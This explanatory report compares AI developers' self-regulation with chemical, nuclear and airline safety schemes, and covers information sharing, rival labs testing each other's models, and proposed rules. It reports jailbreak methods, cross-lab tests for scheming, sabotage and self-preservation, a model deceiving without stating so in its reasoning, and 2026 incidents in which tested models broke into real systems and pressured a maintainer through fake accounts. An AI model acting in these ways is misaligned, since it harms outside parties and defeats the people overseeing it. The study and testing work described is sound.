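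Others object that the comparison makes regulation sound too painless. The investor David Sacks has accused Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and register cars. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Safety rules therefore don't have to ruin an industry, but the burden depends on the rule. Basic security, for example, would cost developers far less than level 5 data centres.

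### Where the comparison holds

The comparison works best for file security up to about level 3, because the methods are familiar, inspectors can check them, and the developer gets part of the benefit. A common standard at this level would be a reasonable equivalent of the seat belt if someone kept it up to date.

Ability tests could also be part of a common minimum, as long as developers treat an unclear result as a reason to add safeguards. The comparison fails for a model's goals because no equivalent of the seat belt exists. In 1955 car makers argued about whether to fit a device that already worked, whereas AI developers would be agreeing to look for one while they continue to build more capable models.

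## Has self-regulation made other industries safer?

An agreement between AI developers would need someone to check that they kept it and penalize them if they didn't. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities and airlines have each tried to improve safety by cooperating within their own industry, with very different arrangements for checks and penalties. Governments regulated all three industries at the same time, so their records can show only what such schemes add to regulation.

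### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme begun in Canada, and required all its members to take part.

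The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for results. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress, the programme did not require outside checks, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

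King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway, for instance because executives felt embarrassed in front of their peers or learned from them. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants at about 1,500 companies reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

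The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same business, and they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined late or left early. The researchers were therefore wary of concluding that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not help.

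The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it. Membership could also work as a "smoke screen" because it made careful and careless companies look alike.

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) partly addresses this by looking at each company's other plants. Suppose a company has plants in New Jersey and Louisiana, and local pressure forces it to clean up the New Jersey plant. Joining Responsible Care then costs the company less, but the pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect the Louisiana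 plant. If the Louisiana plants of such companies pollute more or less than similar plants elsewhere, membership is a likely cause. The method fails if companies share clean technology among their plants.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of lost progress. In an earlier draft, they found increases of only 7 to 9 percent, and not in every version of the analysis. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but they did not find in either draft that membership reduced pollution on average.

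Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a cut of 69 percent. When they matched members' plants with similar plants of non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that the study counted only 304 accidents, each of which killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, so the benefit appears only after adjusting for which companies joined. The larger estimate also meets only a loose statistical standard, under which chance alone would produce such a result up to one time in ten. Membership probably prevented some accidents, but the number is very uncertain.

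Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the programme did better on accidents than on pollution because managers can prevent many accidents cheaply by being attentive, which saves the company money on insurance and lawsuits. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive equipment, and companies gained little from cutting emissions that the law did not limit. If they are right, Responsible Care helped reduce harm that companies paid for themselves, but failed to reduce harm whose costs fell on others.

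From 2005 the programme required members to get certification from an outside body, as King and Lenox had hoped it would. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with non-members at 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the first study could have missed a modest benefit, but the second result is harder to dismiss because plants report their emissions every year. Perhaps certifiers checked that companies had the right procedures but not whether they polluted less.

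### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended strict new federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980 every American utility running or building a reactor had joined.

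The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling and described how it worked around 2010. About 20 inspectors spent two weeks at each site every two years. A third of them came from other utilities just for that inspection. INPO paid its own staff industry salaries so that it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

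INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president privately read out the grades to the chief executives of all 26 utilities, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 led to a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. The utilities also owned a joint insurance company that charged less for plants with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have risked losing its insurance.

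INPO has no legal power over its members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses reactors and can shut them down. An audit for Congress, GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports on the plants they oversaw, but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. INPO tells the NRC when it finds a serious problem.

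The two bodies reinforced each other at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO found the owner's response inadequate and kept pressing it to do more, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Other utilities took this as proof of INPO's power, although the executives left more than three years after the first reports and only the NRC could order the shutdown.

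INPO keeps its reports secret, and its officials argue that utilities would be less candid if the public could read them. But GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC did not issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the utilities privately.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Reactors became more reliable after Three Mile Island. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied unplanned shutdowns at 47 plants, using data on 5,349 periods of operation between 1976 and 1991. Most of these shutdowns begin with an emergency stop, which strains the equipment and can turn a small fault into a serious one. Compared with 1976–1979, the average risk of an unplanned shutdown was 20 percent lower in 1980–1985 and 49 percent lower in 1986–1991. Most of the improvement was at plants that started with a high risk.

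It is very hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO. Every utility joined, so there were no non-member plants for comparison. Over the same period, the NRC demanded better control rooms and training, inspected plants more closely, and kept several unsafe plants shut for years. David and colleagues describe the safety effort as led by the NRC.

The timing is also inconclusive. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, some utilities challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry then gave it more authority. Risk fell faster after 1985, as one would expect if INPO had become more effective, but the NRC's longest shutdowns also came in the late 1980s.

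Later improvements have another possible cause. Utilities eventually sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies, and *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared the opposite. The new owners sold electricity at unregulated prices, so they may have had more reason to prevent faults that shut reactors down. INPO probably helped make plants safer, since its inspections were thorough and its members had strong reasons to listen. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work reduced unexpected shutdowns. But those researchers had no American plants outside INPO for comparison either, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

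### How airlines share their mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the reports other crews could learn from. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

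Airlines later set up their own programmes, in which the company, the FAA and usually the pilots' union review reports together. Since 2007 they have also pooled data, with names removed, to look for dangers that no single airline would notice.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of industry and government, says its work helped cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. It used safety data to choose improvements, such as better cockpit warnings of high ground. But aircraft, training and regulation all improved during the same decade, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the team's effect. As with INPO, nearly all the large companies took part, so there is no good comparison group. The 83 percent drop is therefore weaker evidence of how much sharing helped than the near miss at United is of how it could help.

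The protection pilots receive depends on the FAA's power to punish them, because an offer to waive a penalty only matters to someone who could face one.

### What AI developers have and lack

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. King adds in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful schemes also have a way to revise their rules. These conclusions rest on few cases, and INPO differed from Responsible Care in many ways. But the studies of certification suggest that outside checks are not enough by themselves.

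| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Airline incident reporting | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Companies graded themselves | Every two years, partly by rivals' staff | FAA oversees airlines separately | Some outside testing, with more promised |
| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, insurance costs, lost jobs | FAA can punish what pilots do not report | None in the White House accord |
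| Regulator behind the scheme | Yes, but many emissions were legal | NRC can close a plant | FAA can ground an airline | No American licence needed to release a model |
| Harm from a rival's accident | Shared bad reputation | Could threaten the whole industry | Could put people off flying | Probably some, but rivals may also gain |

Self-regulation can fail badly when the regulator reduces its oversight. According to the National Commission, in 2004 the US financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market. The car makers' braking pledge succeeded without penalties, but its target was easy to measure and companies did not have to reveal secrets.

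Nuclear power may soon provide another test. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC plans fewer inspections, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture. Yet only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Of the others, Oklo said it hoped to join, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully.

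AI developers have less reason than the utilities had to protect one another. Before the power market opened to competition, a utility rarely lost customers to another utility, so it could spend on safety or lend an inspector without helping a competitor. AI developers compete directly, and one company's accident could send customers to its rivals. The National Commission thought INPO would be harder to copy in the oil industry because oil companies' technology changes quickly and they guard it from one another. Both are also true of AI developers.

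AI developers have moved furthest on inspection. Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators, and the companies that signed the White House accord accepted audits. If those audits begin without penalties, developers will be in roughly the same position as chemical makers after 2005, when outside certification made no measurable difference.

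## What can rival developers share with each other?

Developers can exchange safety information without first agreeing on inspections or penalties. A company that hears about a new kind of attack can protect its models even if it agrees with its rivals on nothing else. What a developer risks depends on what it shares:

| What the developer shares | What it costs the developer | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
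| Warnings about attacks and weaknesses | Staff time, and admitting flaws in its own product | Attack methods that work |
| Reports of its own accidents | Embarrassment, and possibly lawsuits or attention from regulators | How it trains and tests models |
| Access to its models for a rival's tests | Bad results that customers may read | Enough answers to help train a competing model |
| Safety research and tools | A lead over rivals in that kind of work | Ideas that also make models more capable |

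### Warnings about threats

The main channel for warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information, after their experts and lawyers spent about a year working out its scope. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

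Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can share:

- Weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.
- Threats to the models themselves, such as who is trying to steal or tamper with them, and how.
- Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

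Members may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or defences. But once an engineer learns that a rival's model can do something, no agreement can make them forget that it is possible.

Jailbreaks are worth sharing because the same trick often works on several companies' models. In 2025 OpenAI found that rephrasing a harmful request as a question about the past could jailbreak both its own models and Anthropic's. A developer that warns its rivals about such a trick gives up very little, though a collection of working jailbreaks would be dangerous if it leaked.

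The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026, members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum had used the information to build test datasets for dangerous questions about biology and hacking. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), the Forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements at member companies. Neither document gives numbers or names a company that changed something. One online commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

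The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share methods for detecting Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation. This helps safety because a copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards, as the Forum's director told Congress (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). But it also protects the three companies' profits, since they would lose sales to cheap copies. Their willingness to cooperate against a common competitor is therefore weak evidence that they would share information that helped only the public.

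The Forum acknowledges that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to rivals. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a government after a serious accident. If sharing could trigger a legal duty to report, companies would withhold information. The concern is reasonable, but the separation also suits the Forum's members, who would rather choose what to tell regulators.

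### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*. Customers could already use all six models. Each company relaxed some safeguards around its models so that they would not interfere with the tests. Both companies published their findings on 27 August.

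Anthropic used simulated situations to test whether OpenAI's models would help with misuse, flatter users, sabotage work or try to preserve themselves. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, and o3 did best, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

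OpenAI (2025) reported results in four areas:

- In one test of whether models follow their instructions, testers gave each model a password and tried to trick it into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores.
- To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but when researchers read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader.
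- On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made more false claims.
- To look for scheming, OpenAI ran each model 100 times through each of 13 scenarios. In one, the model had an impossible coding task and could falsely claim to have finished it. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, while Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse. There was almost no difference between the two companies overall.

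The tests also showed that the companies' models fail in different ways. In one test, the model had to tutor a student in maths without giving away the answers. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy but was more easily fooled by claims that the rules had changed, and the reverse was true of o3. When o3 planned to lie, it usually said so plainly in its reasoning, whereas Opus 4 often didn't, even while deceiving. Monitoring that looks for stated intentions would therefore work better on o3 than on Opus 4. A developer that had tested only models like o3 might not realise that such monitoring works less well on other models.

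OpenAI warned against using the results to rank the companies, because it knew its own models better than Anthropic's and had designed most of the scheming scenarios to catch its own smaller models. The scenarios were also deliberately extreme, so they do not show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. OpenAI had already released a newer model, GPT-5, when it published the results.

heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* quotes Anthropic as writing that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its own tools. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests of less conventional behaviour, such as whistleblowing, but found that it was already working on most of the problems Anthropic identified.

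The companies called the exercise a pilot, and OpenAI wrote that more standardised tools would make future rounds easier. To repeat it, each company would again have to give a competitor special access. Techzine reports that Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access to its models in a dispute that both companies say was unrelated to the tests.

### When models broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers discovered that their models had attacked real systems during security tests. The best-known case was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems, and it examined these incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta confirmed a similar break-in, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company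 during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported Google's case in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

On 3 August the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that some models had also gone beyond the limits of a government test that began on 25 July. It identified 19 such events, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest involved another developer's models. That developer was probably Anthropic, since the institute later described a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer.

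In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems they were attacking were real. The first company to discover such a mistake could have warned its rivals to check their own connections without revealing anything valuable about how it builds models.

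A second useful warning would have been that clearer instructions may not help. The instructions for the British test named several systems that were off limits, but some models still went beyond the scope. When the institute replayed its scenario and told Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). A developer that did not know this might rewrite its instructions after an accident and wrongly think it had fixed the problem.

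It is unclear how many break-ins these warnings could have prevented, because the disclosure dates do not show when each break-in happened. Some companies may have found old incidents only because OpenAI's breach prompted them to look. If so, nobody could have given a warning at the time, and better monitoring would have helped more than better sharing.

The Forum's agreement covers dangerous hacking abilities and autonomous behaviour, so members could have sent such warnings through it. Its published accounts of what members have shared date from before the summer, so they do not show whether any member sent one. The Forum also recommends voluntary sharing of near misses too minor for a formal report. Outside testers could also pass on warnings. The UK institute tests models from several developers, so it can warn all of them about a problem it finds in one company's model.

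### Research and tools

Safety research is the easiest thing to share because a developer can publish it. Anthropic has released Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models, and lists it on its *Alignment Science Blog*. Any developer can use it, including those outside the Forum. Researchers from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also wrote a paper arguing that reading a model's reasoning is an effective but fragile way to detect scheming. The Forum has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations, a small amount for companies as large as its members.

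Publishing a test can make it less useful, because the test may end up in a model's training data, and the model's score is then a weaker guide to how it would behave in a new situation. Test questions about weapons could help attackers, so the Forum plans to distribute some of its materials only privately. The commenter who noted the agreement's secrecy thinks private channels could also make companies' lawyers and press officers more willing to share sensitive research.

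Most of the tools and research that developers are known to have shared are for finding problems. Methods for fixing problems often also make a model a better product, so developers have more reason to keep those methods to themselves.

### Talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He compared this to airlines helping one another on safety and did not think the companies needed an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). A Senate bill from Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would still give AI companies legal protection for sharing some safety information. The talks began before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic,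 OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

As well as sharing information, the companies wanted to create a standards body based on a proposal Hassabis had made in July, modelled on the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. At first they wanted the government to oversee it. According to 李's detailed Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an order for a joint public-private body. Work stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

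By 24 September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to go ahead with a safety group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The group, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors.

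The planners still disagreed about whether the authority should test models itself, since a US government centre already does some of this. They did not expect it to cover Meta or most developers of openly available models at first. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers were also unclear. These late-September reports describe a plan and possible leaders, but no change in how any of the companies tests or releases its models.

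The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, distrusts the project and accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). According to 李, someone who had worked with the Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already helped to found the Forum three years earlier, partly to develop good safety practices for the industry.

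### Does sharing change what developers release?

Perhaps developers share only what they lose little by sharing, and then release the same models on the same schedule as they would have otherwise. The 2025 tests are open to this objection because they covered only models that were already on sale. The Forum's agreement is voluntary, and its published terms restrict how members use a warning but do not require them to act on it.

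Sharing is realistic because, in the payoff table, a developer gains little by withholding a jailbreak warning. It therefore needs little trust in its rivals to keep sending them. Some of the benefits also don't depend on delaying a release, since a model that resists a known jailbreak is safer whenever it comes out.

Shared information could affect releases through developers' safety frameworks. Suppose one company reports that its new model can help novices make a biological weapon. A rival with a similar model and unclear test results would have good reason to add safeguards before launch. But if the first company's safeguards were weak, the same report could help OpenAI or Google invoke the competitor clause in its framework and relax its own safeguards. The Forum's agreement may not prevent this, because it allows members to use what they learn in shaping their internal safety policies.

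The events of summer 2026 suggest that information alone is often not enough to make one developer match another's precautions. Anthropic knew about the Hugging Face breach but did not match OpenAI's pause. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models.

Rivals could influence releases more directly by testing each other's models before launch. But each would then learn what the other was about to sell and how capable it was, information much more sensitive than a list of jailbreaks. An independent tester could examine unreleased models from every developer and pass on only the safety lessons.

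## How could developers adopt common rules, and who would check them?

Developers that only share information remain free to ignore it. A common rule limits them more, but how much depends on who writes it, who checks compliance, and what happens to developers that break it. The arrangements below are listed roughly from loosest to strictest.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What happens to a developer that breaks it |
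|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each developer, from a shared outline | Researchers, journalists and politicians | Criticism |
| White House accord (2026) | Each developer, under four shared headings | An auditor it hires and a committee of its board | Nothing specified |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Each developer, on topics that the law lists | State officials | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
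| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The EU, with the help of independent experts | The European Commission | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or a ban from the EU market |
| Hassabis's proposal | An industry-funded standards body | The same body, under federal oversight | Nothing at first, later perhaps a sales ban |
| Altman's proposal | An international forum led by the United States | The forum | Loss of access to frontier models and markets |
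| Amodei's proposal | A federal agency | The agency | The agency blocks the model's release |

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release any model whose risk it could not keep below that level.

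METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other eight, among them Mistral, IBM and the Chinese company Zhipu, broke their promise to publish one. This promise was the easiest to check, but the commitments contained no penalty for breaking it.

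The remaining promises are harder to check, because each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has stayed within it. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British politicians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published detailed safety information. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The promise not to build a model that is too dangerous looks weaker now that several developers have competitor clauses.

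### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order of the same day that replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the Seoul commitments, did not sign the accord.

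The accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The layers are:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. Staff with enough power to stop models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
3. Assessment by outside auditors.
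4. An independent committee of the company's board, which reviews progress on the controls.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also told reporters that it is very hard for someone to come in and examine such complex models, which outside auditors would have to do under the third layer.

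The people involved disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord a start, although Zuckerberg had earlier opposed a single set of rules for the industry. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord's text mentions future "laws or regulations" but does not specify them. Alex Pascal, who runs a research centre on technology and society at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

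On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff can find a problem and still fail to stop it, so the inner layers may not be enough, and a lot depends on the auditors and the board.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Trump had created this group in October and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of it, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

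| Step | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Convene independent directors to check whether the company is keeping the accord (a goal, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

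These are deadlines for setting things up. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The list also doesn't require them to publish their findings, and it doesn't give anyone the power to act on them.

The standards due in January are each company's own. An auditor could confirm that two developers both follow their internal standards even if one's were much weaker, so a careful developer would learn little about whether its rival was equally careful. Responsible Care, which set no targets for results, had a similar weakness.

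The companies could still make the accord firmer. The controls are supposed to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors can count how often models break into systems, and if all six companies agreed to publish that number, the accord would be closer to the car makers' braking pledge.

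### State laws that make frameworks binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. They must publish a report on each new model and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to tell the state about a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

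Each developer still decides how strict its framework is. It can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken a framework unnoticed, but it may also discourage ambitious promises, since a company that promises less is less likely to break its word. Bad publicity would probably hurt a company more than a fine, because the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that must publish a framework.

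New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The Trump administration opposes such laws, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against what The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". Members of Congress have also tried to override state AI laws, but Duball reported in September 2026 that states were still passing them.

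Private lawsuits may cost developers more than state fines. A class action over the Hugging Face breach accuses OpenAI of violating California's law on unauthorised access to computers. Anthropic has warned its investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply to harm from its chatbots. Unlike an accord, a lawsuit can force a company to pay the people it harmed, but only after the harm has happened.

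### The EU's Code of Practice

EU officials can judge whether a developer's framework is good enough and whether the developer follows it. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general models in the EU to assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The Act gives little detail about how to do this, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

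A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks. In most cases it must also let independent evaluators test the model. It has between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. Developers still propose their own limits on acceptable risk, but they have to justify those limits to a regulator.

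Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act requires.

Meta's refusal does not exempt it from the Act. Signing the Code is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies, and a company that doesn't sign has to show this another way. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market.

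These rules come closer than any others in force to the law that put seat belts in American cars, because they apply to every company selling in the market. But unlike a car, an AI model can cause harm before anyone buys it, and it is less clear how far the Act covers a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

### Three proposals from the leading developers

Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, all three want outsiders to test these models before release, and a body that can limit access to the ones it considers too dangerous. Each compared this body to an existing one:

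- Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release from its first day.
- Hassabis wants a standards body like FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. The industry would pay for it and the government would oversee it. It would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of selling a model.
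- Altman wants an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Led by the United States, it would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to get them to comply.

Hassabis's body could start soonest because it needs no new law, but a careless company could skip a voluntary review. Amodei's agency could stop that company, but Congress would probably have to create the agency. On the day of the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Altman's forum is the only one designed mainly to reach developers in other countries, but it would have the least leverage over a country with capable models of its own, such as China.

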